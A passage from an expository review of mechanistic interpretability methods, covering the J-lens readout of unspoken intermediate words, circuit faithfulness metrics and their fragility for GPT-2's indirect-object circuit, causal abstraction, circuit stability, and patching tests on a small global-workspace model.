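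The part in square brackets is the Jacobian, a square table of numbers. Each entry gives the effect of one component of the middle vector on one component of the final vector.

A Jacobian from a single prompt depends heavily on what that prompt is about. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over many texts, over all starting positions t and over all positions t′ from there onwards:

J(ℓ) = average over texts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).

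They use 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, sampled to resemble the text that models learn from. Each sequence contains 8,256 pairs of positions, so the average covers roughly eight million Jacobians per layer. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they stop at the second-to-last layer by default, because including the last one sometimes adds noise.)

The last step is the usual unembedding:

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ) · h)).

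Sorting the result gives a ranked list of tokens. Each row of the matrix W_U · J(ℓ) is the J-lens vector for one token, and a token ranks high when h has a large dot product with that vector. Leaving out J(ℓ) gives the logit lens.

Dehaene and Naccache call the averaging the "conceptual heart of the method". A toy example shows its effect. Let x be the strength of a "spider" vector at some middle layer. Suppose the later layers raise the score of the word "spider" by x · s and the score of "8" by x · q, where s is 1 in texts that have reached a place to name an animal, q is 1 in texts that ask for a number of legs, and both are otherwise 0. On the prompt about webs, q is 1 and s is 0, so a Jacobian from this prompt alone would tie the vector to "8". Averaged over 1,000 ordinary texts, of which 50 have a place to name an animal and 2 ask about legs, the same vector raises "spider" by 0.05x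 and "8" by only 0.002x. The averaged lens therefore labels the vector "spider", because that is the word it contributes to across contexts, even though this prompt used it to produce "8".

In another of the invited commentaries, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives a related reason why the J-lens skips ahead less than the tuned lens. The tuned lens is a fitted map, so it learns whatever tends to occur with a concept, including what later layers compute from it. The J-lens uses the Jacobian, which measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that later computation, so its readout stays closer to what the vector currently holds.

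The J-lens also counts words that may come after the next one. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up basketball at the word "Jordan", although "basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word and may well come up a few words later. Nanda attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to the fact that it counts these later words.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew the unspoken intermediate word in advance. The J-lens recovered these words best on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. The tuned lens came last, and found almost nothing on the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break. However, the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token, while the J-lens was worse at this than the logit lens through most of the network. The team built both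 the J-lens and the test sets, and chose only single-token intermediates, which suits the J-lens, so the comparison should be read with caution.

*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, repeats the spider example on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" become visible only after layer 26, and "eight" follows at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replace it. This is a single prompt, but it illustrates how the J-lens can reveal relevant words in earlier layers than the logit lens.

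### The J-space and its size

The vocabulary has more tokens than a residual stream vector has numbers, so combinations of J-lens vectors can produce practically any internal state. Similarly, three arrows in different directions are more than enough to reach every point on a sheet of paper. If any sum of J-lens vectors counted, the J-space would include everything in the model, even its most trivial bookkeeping.

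Gurnee and colleagues avoid this by allowing only a few vectors at a time, and only in positive amounts. A state belongs to the J-space if it has the form

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, with every a ≥ 0,

where the v's are J-lens vectors and k is usually no more than 25. For an ordinary state h, an algorithm searches for the sum of this kind that comes closest to h. That sum is the J-space component of h, and whatever remains is the non-J-space component. Despite its name, the J-space is not a separate region of the network or a fixed set of neurons.

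The researchers arrived at the limit of 25 by adding J-lens vectors until the next one improved the match less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened at around 25 vectors.

To estimate the size of the J-space, the researchers measured how much of the variance in the model's internal states such a sum explains. Any 25 directions will explain some of it by chance, so they subtracted the share explained by a random set of the same size. The remainder never exceeded 10%. The figure varies with the kind of vector. For concept vectors built from prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name, the J-space component held a median of 6–7% of the variance. For probes of unspoken intermediates like "spider", it typically held 10–15%.

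*J-Space* points out that a 10% share of the variance is not 10% of the model's dimensions, and that variance does not translate directly into an amount of information. Variance also doesn't measure importance, which researchers can test only by changing the contents of the J-space and observing the effect on the output.

A future lens might draw the boundary elsewhere, so Gurnee and colleagues also propose a distance between two candidate spaces F and G. If d_F(x) is the distance from an internal state x to the nearest point in F, then

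Δ(F, G) = √( average over x of (d_F(x) − d_G(x))² ).

Two candidates count as close if they approximate the model's actual states about equally well. This standard is lenient when the components are this small, because two lenses that each captured 8% of every state would have a distance of zero even if they captured entirely different parts of it.

### Watching a sum being worked out

The clearest readout of multi-step reasoning comes from Claude Opus 4.5 on the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The model answers 49 straight away, and the intermediate results, 21 and 42, appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

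Gurnee and colleagues tracked how high 21, 42 and 49 ranked in the J-lens at the last token of the prompt. All three are missing for roughly the first third of the network. They then rise together, which is weak evidence of reasoning because a model might favour numbers in general once it recognises a sum. They separate around layer 71. The number 21 reaches the top first, 42 gets there about eight layers later, and 49 reaches it only in the final layers.

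If the model had simply memorised the answer, we wouldn't expect 21 and 42 to lead the list, let alone in the order the calculation requires. The exact spacing is less reliable, because the layer numbers are percentages and the researchers sampled only 25 layers, so "eight layers" is about two sampling steps. Nanda also raises this point and thinks the bands may be less sharp than they look. He still finds the result persuasive, partly because concept vectors built without the J-lens, by averaging differences between internal states, point to the same bands of layers.

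A smaller example shows the same progression while the model does an unrelated task. When told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, Sonnet 4.5 copies the sentence, and in the middle of the word "crookedly" the readout moves from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then to "seven". These are again associations that show when each number becomes readable. Interventions are needed to establish that 42 depends on 21 in the earlier example.

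### Where probes and lenses disagree

A probe and a lens can give opposite answers about the same text. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave a model JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was in Python. They repeated this with tense, part of speech and capital letters, using 24 texts for each. They also built a probe for the text's real property and removed the probe's J-space component so that it couldn't just pick up the same words as the lens.

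The instruction usually raised the name of the imagined property in the J-lens by several standard deviations, but moved the probe by about one at most. Texts that really had the property moved the probe by three to six. Sometimes the probe detected a property that the lens did not. For example, a sentence in the past tense raised the tense probe by six standard deviations while "past" stayed far down the J-lens list. A word in the readout may therefore describe something the model was only told to imagine, and a model can register a property without its name appearing in the readout.

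### Missing concepts and false positives

Concepts that don't have their own token show up only in fragments. "Photosynthesis" appears as "phot" and "blackmail" as "black", and the reader has to guess the rest. The arithmetic example also depends on the model having single tokens for multi-digit numbers. Nanda notes that many models split numbers into single digits, so an intermediate result such as twenty-two would have no vector of its own in those models.

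Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix the J-lens's trouble with longer words by building a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 common words, they collected passages that lead up to the word and averaged the model's internal states just before it. On 126 multi-hop prompts, the J-lens got much worse as the hidden word grew longer, while the template lens worked about equally well at all lengths. But the template lens sometimes shows the final answer instead of the hidden word, as the tuned lens does. Both the J-lens and the template lens produce lists of words without showing how the words relate, so a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whose legs they are.

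J-lens readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network. Those layers may hold nothing that the model could put into words, or they may hold such content in a form that an average over so many later layers cannot recover. The researchers do not know which, so a noisy readout from these layers is not evidence that reasoning hasn't begun.

The opposite error is to see a meaningful word where there is none. With 25 layers and ten words at each, there are 250 words to look through at a single token position and 5,000 across a 20-token prompt. A word chosen in advance will rarely be among them by chance. A reader who accepts any suggestive word is much more likely to find one by chance, which is the same problem as in the dead salmon study. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed their target words beforehand, the words almost never appeared unless the prompt gave the model a reason to think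 of them, which is reassuring for tests that use preselected words. For open-ended reading, Nanda expects many false positives and would like someone to measure the rate. He would use the J-lens mainly to suggest hypotheses to check with other methods.

The J-lens is tied by design to verbal report, so whatever it finds will look like words. This also limits what a readout can show about the format of a model's reasoning. If a model reasoned partly with contents it could never put into words, the J-lens would miss them, and the model's reasoning would seem entirely verbal.

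## Scoring a proposed circuit: faithfulness and its rivals

The "spider" readout and the swap to "ant" each concern one concept at one step of a computation. A proposed circuit is a larger claim, about the whole path from prompt to answer. Researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, and whose edges carry one component's output to another's input. A circuit is a part of this graph that supposedly does one task with little help from the rest. To test it, researchers ablate the components outside the circuit by replacing their outputs with uninformative values, then measure how much of the model's behaviour remains.

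### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed the circuit that later researchers have studied most. The circuit is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Its task is to complete a sentence with the indirect object. For example, the right continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary".

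The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, so the model typically gave "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". The right name scored higher in 99.3% of sentences.

The proposed circuit has 26 heads, which find the repeated name, rule it out and copy the other one. At the second "John", "duplicate token" heads detect that the name has occurred before, and where. "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) bring this information to the end of the sentence and steer attention away from "John". "Name mover" heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two "negative name movers" lower the score of the right answer, and eight "backup name movers" take over if the main ones fail.

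Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. One head at a time, they replaced the head's input to a later component with its value from a sentence about three unrelated people, and looked for the heads where this changed the logit difference most.

### Three criteria

Let M be the full model and C the circuit, and let F be the average logit difference when everything outside the named part is ablated. Faithfulness compares the circuit with the model:

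faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|.

Wang and colleagues reported a gap of 0.46. The circuit's own logit difference was therefore 3.10, which is 87% of 3.56.

A faithful circuit can still leave out much of what the model uses. When the researchers ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads replaced them. In the extreme case, a model might have two identical routes to the answer, either of which is enough. A circuit containing only one route would be perfectly faithful but omit half of the mechanism.

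Completeness is a check for such omissions. The researchers remove the same set of components K from the circuit and from the model, and compare what is left:

incompleteness(K) = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

This should be small for every K inside the circuit. In the two-route example, removing the known route leaves the circuit with no working route, while the other route still works in the model.

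Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and found only small gaps. A greedy search, which added one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found gaps of up to 3.09, compared with the intact model's score of 3.56. The circuit roughly matches the intact model, but the two can behave very differently when the same few heads are removed from both. The sets found by the search mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not tell from them what the circuit was missing.

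Minimality concerns the opposite error, which is including components that do nothing. For each component v there should be some set K for which removing v as well makes a difference:

minimality(v, K) = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|.

Removing other heads first is often necessary, because they can hide v's contribution. The paper's appendix lists the results for every head. Five are below, with the layer number before the dot and the head number after it.

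| Head v | Removed beforehand (K) | F before removing v | F after | Change as a share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover 9.9 | Nothing | 2.62 | 2.26 | 10% |
| S-inhibition head 7.9 | The other three S-inhibition heads | 0.92 | 0.24 | 19% |
| Induction head 5.5 | Three other induction heads | 2.12 | 0.97 | 32% |
| Negative name mover 10.7 | The other negative name mover | 3.13 | 4.07 | 26% |
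| Backup name mover 11.9 | The other name movers and the negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

Induction heads help detect the repetition by attending to the word after the name's first appearance. Every head changed the logit difference by at least 1%, which is a low bar. In the first row, where nothing is removed, the circuit's logit difference is 2.62, or 74% of the model's, but the main text implies 3.10.

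Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so it came closer to the full model than the 26-head circuit did. But random and class-by-class removals easily showed that it was incomplete. Anyone who ranked the two circuits by faithfulness alone would have picked the worse description of the model. (The greedy search found similarly large gaps in both.)

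Completeness and minimality involve searching through subsets, so *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes statistical tests of a circuit that don't require this search.

### Choices behind the headline number

Wang and colleagues got 87% using mean ablation. They replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that use the same template but mention three unrelated names. This removes information about which name was repeated but keeps whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, which also removes the shared information that later components may depend on. Resample ablation replaces it with the output from a single other sentence.

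In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then varied the method on the indirect-object circuit.

| Choice | Original method | Alternative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to ablate | Nodes | Edges | Much higher |
| Replacement value | Mean | Resampled | Lower (statistically clear only for nodes) |
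| Token positions | Specific positions for each head | All positions | Lower |
| Sample used for the mean | About seven sentences per template | A larger sample | Higher |
| Averaging | Ratio of averages | Average of ratios | Much higher |

Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one receives. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, so ablating edges at those positions is the closest test of their hypothesis. The median score on that test was well over 100%, meaning the ablated model favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues suspect that such a score would have made Wang and colleagues less confident in their circuit and perhaps led them to a different one.

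The order of averaging sounds like a detail, but it can change the result completely. Take a hypothetical test with two sentences. The full model's logit differences are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. The ratio of averages is

(3.0 + 1.0) / (4.0 + 0.5) = 89%,

and the average of ratios is

(3.0/4.0 + 1.0/0.5) / 2 = 138%.

The second method gives great weight to sentences on which the full model has almost no preference. Miller and colleagues found individual sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The first method avoids this problem, but sentences where the circuit overshoots can cancel out those where it falls short. On their evidence, the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on average but fails to do so on many individual sentences.

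The choice of ablation partly defines the task, so there is not always a correct one. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, in which one edge carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same for every input, so the edge seems unnecessary under resampling, which leaves them intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys them. Earlier researchers had tested search algorithms that used resampling against an answer key based on zero ablation, and the algorithms seemed to make mistakes. With a matching key, the algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly. For the sentence about Mary and John, mean ablation would test for a circuit that only selects which name comes next, while zero ablation would test for one that also predicts that the next word is a name.

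### What later benchmarks fixed

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, standardised much of this. Their faithfulness score has a baseline:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

where m is a logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing beyond this baseline, and 1 means that it matches the full model. The baseline matters. If ablating everything had left a logit difference of 1.00 in the indirect-object task, a circuit at 3.10 would score 2.10/2.56, or 82%, instead of 87%.

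The benchmark supplies a fixed set of altered prompts for the ablations. It evaluates each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so that nobody can choose a flattering size. Mueller and colleagues compute two numbers from the resulting curve. The first is the area under the curve, which is higher for circuits that do the task better. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which increases with any departure from the model, so 0 is best.

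The negative name movers show why one number was not enough to score a circuit. Removing both from the indirect-object circuit raised its logit difference to 4.07, or 114% of the full model's. The circuit without them is better at isolating what helps the model answer correctly, but it is a less accurate description of what the model does, since the real model has those heads.

On the second measure, where lower is better, random circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small scored 0.75 and the best methods scored 0.02 to 0.03. For harder school science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, random circuits scored 0.74 and the best method scored 0.18. So the methods were near-perfect on the classic task but not on more realistic questions.

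A common standard makes methods comparable, but it does not show that the standard's ablation is the right one. Edge attribution patching, a fast search method, scored 0.03 (lower is better) on the GPT-2 task when it searched with the benchmark's own kind of ablation and 0.29 with mean ablation. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because a search does best under the conditions of the final test. They also say that the choice of altered prompt largely defines the task, and Miller and colleagues reached a similar conclusion.

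*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition on the same benchmark, in which circuits improved when entrants combined several search methods or filtered out components with unstable contributions.

### Several explanations with perfect scores

Even when researchers agree on a test, more than one explanation may pass it. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data could single out one set of parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether interpretability's criteria similarly single out one explanation.

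They trained networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for each of the two cases where the inputs differ. Both methods always give the same answer, but their intermediate results differ.

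The researchers first enumerated the subnetworks and found many that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each of these circuits, they found several assignments of logic gates to neurons that fitted the activations. They then started with two candidate algorithms and intervened on groups of neurons to find ones that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate variables. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, each at several places in the network.

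These explanations compete because each attributes the same behaviour to a different algorithm or a different location in the network. A network this small computing XOR is very different from a language model, but a larger network contains far more subnetworks. Researchers cannot enumerate them all, so they would usually not know whether a rival with the same score exists.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that two perfect explanations of a model can disagree. Someone who wants to predict or control the model may be satisfied with any explanation that allows it. But the claim that a model reasons through a particular intermediate step needs more, since the explanations can disagree about that step. The paper discusses stricter criteria and the option of requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*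 (2026) instead tests whether two models share an interpretation without first working out what it is.

### Fitting an algorithm to a network

In causal abstraction, the researcher starts with a simple algorithm and matches each of its variables to some part of the network's internal state. The researcher then checks whether intervening on a variable has the same effect as intervening on the matching part of the network.

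Mueller and colleagues give the example of carrying the one in addition. In 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In 30 + 47, there is no carry. If the researcher puts the second sum's carry into the first, the algorithm returns 32. The researcher then copies the part of the network's state proposed to match the carry from the second sum's run into the first's. If the network also outputs 32, the proposed match passes the trial. Its interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such trials it passes.

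An algorithm's variables rarely correspond to single neurons, so researchers use an alignment map to translate the network's internal state into new coordinates where each variable has its own place. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions.

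The main assumptions are that different inputs lead to different internal states and that each possible output can be reached from some internal state. Roughly, a sufficiently flexible map can then identify the input from the internal state and compute the algorithm's variables itself. After the interchange, it can convert the result back to a state from which the remaining layers produce the required output. The network then appears to implement an algorithm that the map carried out. A probe causes the same problem if it learns to infer "spider" from "webs" itself.

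In practice, too, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on the indirect-object task with randomly initialised language models. They also fitted the task's algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task.

The usual safeguard is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. The proof then no longer applies, and a match can fail. In *MIB*, a method that learns a rotation found the variable for the final answer on easy science questions with up to 99% accuracy in Llama-3.1 8B, but its best layer reached only 65% for the carry in two-digit addition. The 99% result is stronger evidence because the method can score low. The low score on addition may mean that the model does not add by carrying, or that it stores the carry in a form that no rotation can isolate.

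Researchers have not settled whether linear maps are the right restriction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, but reports no known causal variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model. It also notes that in neuroscience, where researchers fit similar maps from brain activity to models, some critics consider linear maps too restrictive and others too permissive.

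Another way to limit the map is to account for its complexity. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training went on, so a map's simplicity does seem to reflect something about the network. But they know of no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a given increase in complexity. In the BlackboxNLP competition, non-linear methods substantially improved the locating of variables. They may have found variables that linear methods miss, or done more of the computation themselves. A reasonable check would be to fit the same kind of map to a random network and see how well it does.

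### Repeating the search

A published circuit is usually the result of one search on one set of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat it as an estimate and measure how much it varies. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: the indirect-object task, subject-verb agreement, and predicting a later year than the one in the prompt.

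To simulate drawing other prompts, they made 100 new datasets by sampling from the original with replacement, and repeated the search on each. They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of edges found in at least one of them, so identical circuits score 1.

| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Share of prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
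|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the same dataset | 0.561 | 44% |
| New dataset from the same generator | 0.790 | 30% |
| Prompts paraphrased | 0.799 | 15% |

At 0.561, two circuits of 100 edges each would have about 72 in common. Resampling the old prompts changes the circuit more than generating new ones, which seems odd. One reason may be that a sample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the original prompts, some of them several times, so the search uses less varied prompts. The paraphrasing average also leaves out the verb task.

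The instability begins with the measured effects of single edges. In GPT-2 small, the researchers computed the exact effect of ablating each edge on each prompt, and the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With the fast approximations that most searches use, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. A search keeps the edges whose average effect is above a threshold, so small changes in the averages can add or remove many edges. Circuits in the two Llama models varied more than those in GPT-2 small.

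Changing the search settings can have an even larger effect. For the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations. Six gave circuits that disagreed with the model on 19–20% of prompts, so they were about equally good on this measure. Yet two of the six, which differed in how the search averaged the scores and what it used for the ablation, had a Jaccard index of only 0.086. One had 10 edges and the other 28, so the index could not have exceeded 0.36, but only three of the smaller circuit's edges were also in the larger one.

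The results for the other two tasks in that model need more caution. Every indirect-object circuit there disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. These were poor circuits, so their instability is weak evidence about whether a good circuit would be stable.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamplings. They also distinguish the instability they measured, which more prompts or better approximations might reduce, from non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data. Because their index counts every edge equally, circuits with a low score might still share a stable core while their minor edges change.

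### What a score of 87% allows one to say

Researchers tested the indirect-object circuit by replacing the output of each attention head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences about three other people. The score shows only that, with this replacement, GPT-2 small keeps on average 87% of its preference for the right name on sentences from these 15 templates.

The 87% score does not mean that the circuit gets 87% of sentences right or explains 87% of how the model does the task. It also does not mean that the 26 heads are enough on their own, because Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running. When they ablated every MLP after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the wrong name had a higher logit than the right one. The score also does not rule out another circuit that would do as well.

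The evidence for this circuit is stronger than its score alone, because the researchers also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated "John", the wrong answer, above "Mary" 23% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead, the model made this error only 0.4% of the time.

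A faithfulness score also doesn't measure whether the model computes intermediate results, which a claim of internal reasoning requires. Wang and colleagues tested this in a separate patching experiment on the four S-inhibition heads. They replaced these heads' outputs with those from a sentence in which "Mary" and "John" had changed places in the first clause. The repeated name was still "John", but its first mention was now in the other position. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". The model has to compute the position of the repeated name, which neither the prompt nor the answer states. The experiment is evidence that GPT-2 small computes and uses an unwritten intermediate result on this task, whether the circuit's faithfulness score is 87% or 74%.

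## Small networks built with a known computation

Patching the S-inhibition heads gives good evidence about GPT-2 small, but nobody already knows exactly what that model computes, so if patching sometimes led researchers to the wrong conclusion, they might never find out. In a small network built to test such methods, researchers can list every route that information could take, and in some cases they know the computation because they chose it. They can then run a test on the network and compare the result with what they already know.

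### Networks with an answer key

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the network's computation is known exactly. But the network is not much like a trained one. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of its weights and activations are zero, and that it never packs several features into overlapping directions. A method that works on compiled networks might therefore fail on trained ones.

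Gupta and colleagues instead trained 86 transformers to follow circuits chosen in advance. During training, they replaced internal values with values from other inputs, and penalised the network whenever its output differed from what the circuit would give after the same replacement. Parts of the network outside the circuit could still influence the answer, so they also penalised the network if replacing values in those parts changed its output. The resulting weights look much more like those of ordinary trained networks.

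In both approaches, the researcher specifies the computation, so neither can show whether a model would learn to use a workspace. To test that, the researcher has to fix the routes information can take through the network and let training determine the computation.

### A language model with one channel between its modules

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) presents a language model of this kind called Access-First Global Workspace (AFGW). It has 6.9 million parameters, compared with 124 million in GPT-2 small. Each input describes a world of four objects, four people and four places in short sentences such as "The holder of football is Jeff" and "Jeff is in the room". Some questions need only one of these facts, while composition questions, such as "Where is the football?", need two.

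AFGW has four modules. One gets only the sentences about who holds what, and another gets only the sentences about where people are. The other two have no memory and only compete for space in the workspace. When the question is where the football is, the location module, which He and Wu call the receiver, has to produce the answer. They call the module with the information about who holds the football the source.

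The model runs four rounds for each token it generates:

1. The two reading modules each form queries, which are vectors that select sentences from the module's own memory. The queries depend on the module's state, the question and the latest broadcast.
2. Every module updates its state and writes a packet, which is a vector of 640 numbers.
3. The workspace mixes the packets and sends the mixture to every module for the next round.

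If p₁ to p₄ are the packets and π₁ to π₄ are learned weights, the mixture is

broadcast = π₁p₁ + π₂p₂ + π₃p₃ + π₄p₄.

The weights add up to 1 or less, because some of the weight can go to an empty option.

The part of the model that produces words has no access to the workspace. Its inputs are the question, the answer so far, and the receiver's final state and last memory read. The holder's name can therefore reach the location module only through the broadcast, and it can affect the answer only through what that module does with it. He and Wu decided which module reads which sentences and which module answers. Training provided only the correct answers, so the model had to learn what to send, when to send it and how to use it.

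### Relay and recombination

Suppose that Jeff holds the football and is in the room, and that the model correctly answers "room". The source may have sent Jeff's identity, which the receiver used to look up his location. The receiver would then be combining the message with information of its own, which He and Wu call recombination. Global workspace theory describes this kind of use. Alternatively, the message may already have contained "room" and the receiver only passed it on, which is called relay.

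Accuracy cannot separate the two, since both give "room". Ablation cannot either, because cutting the channel breaks both.

Activation patching seems more promising. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, a donor and a recipient, and transplants the source's packet from the donor run into the recipient run. In the recipient world, Bill is in the hospital. An ordinary donor changes only the fact available to the source, so Bill now holds the football and is still in the hospital. The answer is then "hospital" whether the transplanted packet identifies Bill, and the receiver looks up his location, or the packet already contains the donor's answer.

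He and Wu remove the ambiguity by moving Bill in the donor world as well.

| Donor world | Answer if the receiver ignores the packet | Answer if it relays the packet | Answer if it recombines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill holds the football and is in the hospital | room | hospital | hospital |
| Bill holds the football and is in the kitchen | room | kitchen | hospital |

In the second row, "hospital" is right only in a hybrid world that takes the football's holder from the donor and everyone's location from the recipient, so He and Wu call it the hybrid answer. They used only the facts to select cases with three different answers, before looking at any model's output.

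The idea of a patch that mixes two inputs predates He and Wu's work. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, transplanted middle-layer vectors between inputs in 18 open language models. If one input asked for the city in a story and the other contained a story about Bob in Paris, the patched model answered "Paris", combining the question from the first with the story from the second. He and Wu added a check of the method on networks whose computation they knew.

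### Checking the transplant against the truth

This check used two small designs, separate from AFGW. In the relay design, the receiver first sends the source an encoded copy of its records. The source has to use them to work out the answer, because the part that produces the answer receives only the source's packet. In the recombination design, the source sends information about the person, and the receiver looks that person up in its own memory.

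He and Wu trained two networks of each design. All four answered all 1,024 test questions correctly. With the channel off, the relay networks got 27 and 62 right and the recombination networks got 269 and 262, so all four depended on the channel. The transplant also changed every output in all four. None of these results distinguishes the two designs.

In the three-answer transplant, both relay networks gave the donor's answer in all 1,024 cases, and both recombination networks gave the hybrid answer in all 1,024. So the test does not always favour recombination. However, each of these networks only relays or only recombines, and a network that partly relays would give a less clear result.

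### Four tests of the workspace

The main results come from four AFGW models, two trained on each of two sets of worlds, from different random starting points. He and Wu tested each model on 512 composition questions about new worlds, 2,048 in all.

The first test is whether the models depend on the workspace. With the workspace on, they correctly answered 98% of the composition questions and 99% of the questions that needed only one fact. He and Wu then set every broadcast to zero as the modules received it. Accuracy fell by 69 to 78 percentage points on composition questions but by at most 2.3 on one-fact questions, so the ablation did not simply break the models.

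The models lost more accuracy than the design required. An ideal guesser who had only the question and the receiver's memory would get 46–53% of the composition questions right, but the models got 21–27%. An input of zeros is unfamiliar to a trained network, which might explain part of the gap. But in four other models, trained on fewer worlds, accuracy fell about as far when He and Wu replaced the broadcast with an average broadcast or one from another input.

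He and Wu next tested content use with the three-answer transplant. They replaced only the packet that the source writes in the third round, because the receiver reads it just before answering. With the transplant, the models gave the hybrid answer in 97.2% of cases, the donor's answer in 1.0%, and the original answer in 0.7%. Without it, they gave the hybrid answer in 0.4% of cases. As a control, He and Wu transplanted the packet from the fourth round, which no module reads, and this changed no output.

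A model can also miss the hybrid answer because it would get the hybrid world wrong anyway. The four models with less training gave the hybrid answer in only 61–73% of cases, but in 90–96% of cases each model's output matched its own output when given the hybrid world as a normal input. A low hybrid rate may therefore reflect a weak model rather than an unused message.

The third test examines how the broadcast affects the answer. It can change the receiver's queries, and so what the receiver looks up, or it can enter the receiver's state directly. He and Wu recorded the receiver's last-round queries from the normal run and the transplant run, then combined each set with each broadcast. The table gives the share of hybrid answers.

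| | Queries from the normal run | Queries from the transplant run |
|---|---|---|
| Normal broadcast | 0.4% | 97.2% |
| Broadcast with the transplanted packet | 0.4% | 97.2% |

The answer depends on the queries, regardless of which broadcast is present. Restoring the normal queries while leaving the transplanted packet in place brought back the complete original output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. Installing the transplant's queries under the normal broadcast reproduced the transplant's output in 2,047 cases.

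The test needs to both restore the queries and install them alone. If the answer changed only when the broadcast and the queries changed together, restoring the queries would still undo the effect, but installing them alone would not reproduce it.

The queries also identify a particular person. Random changes of the same size preserved 93–97% of the transplant's effect. In another control, He and Wu used a donor in which a third person, Cara, held the football. Installing only the queries from that transplant made the models give Cara's location in 572 of 586 cases, although the receiver's memory was unchanged.

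For the last test, breadth, He and Wu trained a separate version of the model twice. One source has information about who holds each object, and three receivers have information about people's locations, colours and access rights. Transplanting one packet made all three receivers give their own hybrid answers in 84% of 1,024 trials, compared with 3% without the transplant. The three receivers never all copied the donor's answers in the same trial. When He and Wu changed one receiver's queries, the outputs of the other two stayed exactly the same. These results support the claim that the model broadcasts the same content to several receivers, though each receiver was designed to need the holder's name.

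### Models that relay or ignore the broadcast

The 97% figure is less surprising than it looks, because the source in the main models cannot read anyone's location and so is very unlikely to have computed the answer and sent it. When such a model answers composition questions correctly, recombination is the most likely explanation.

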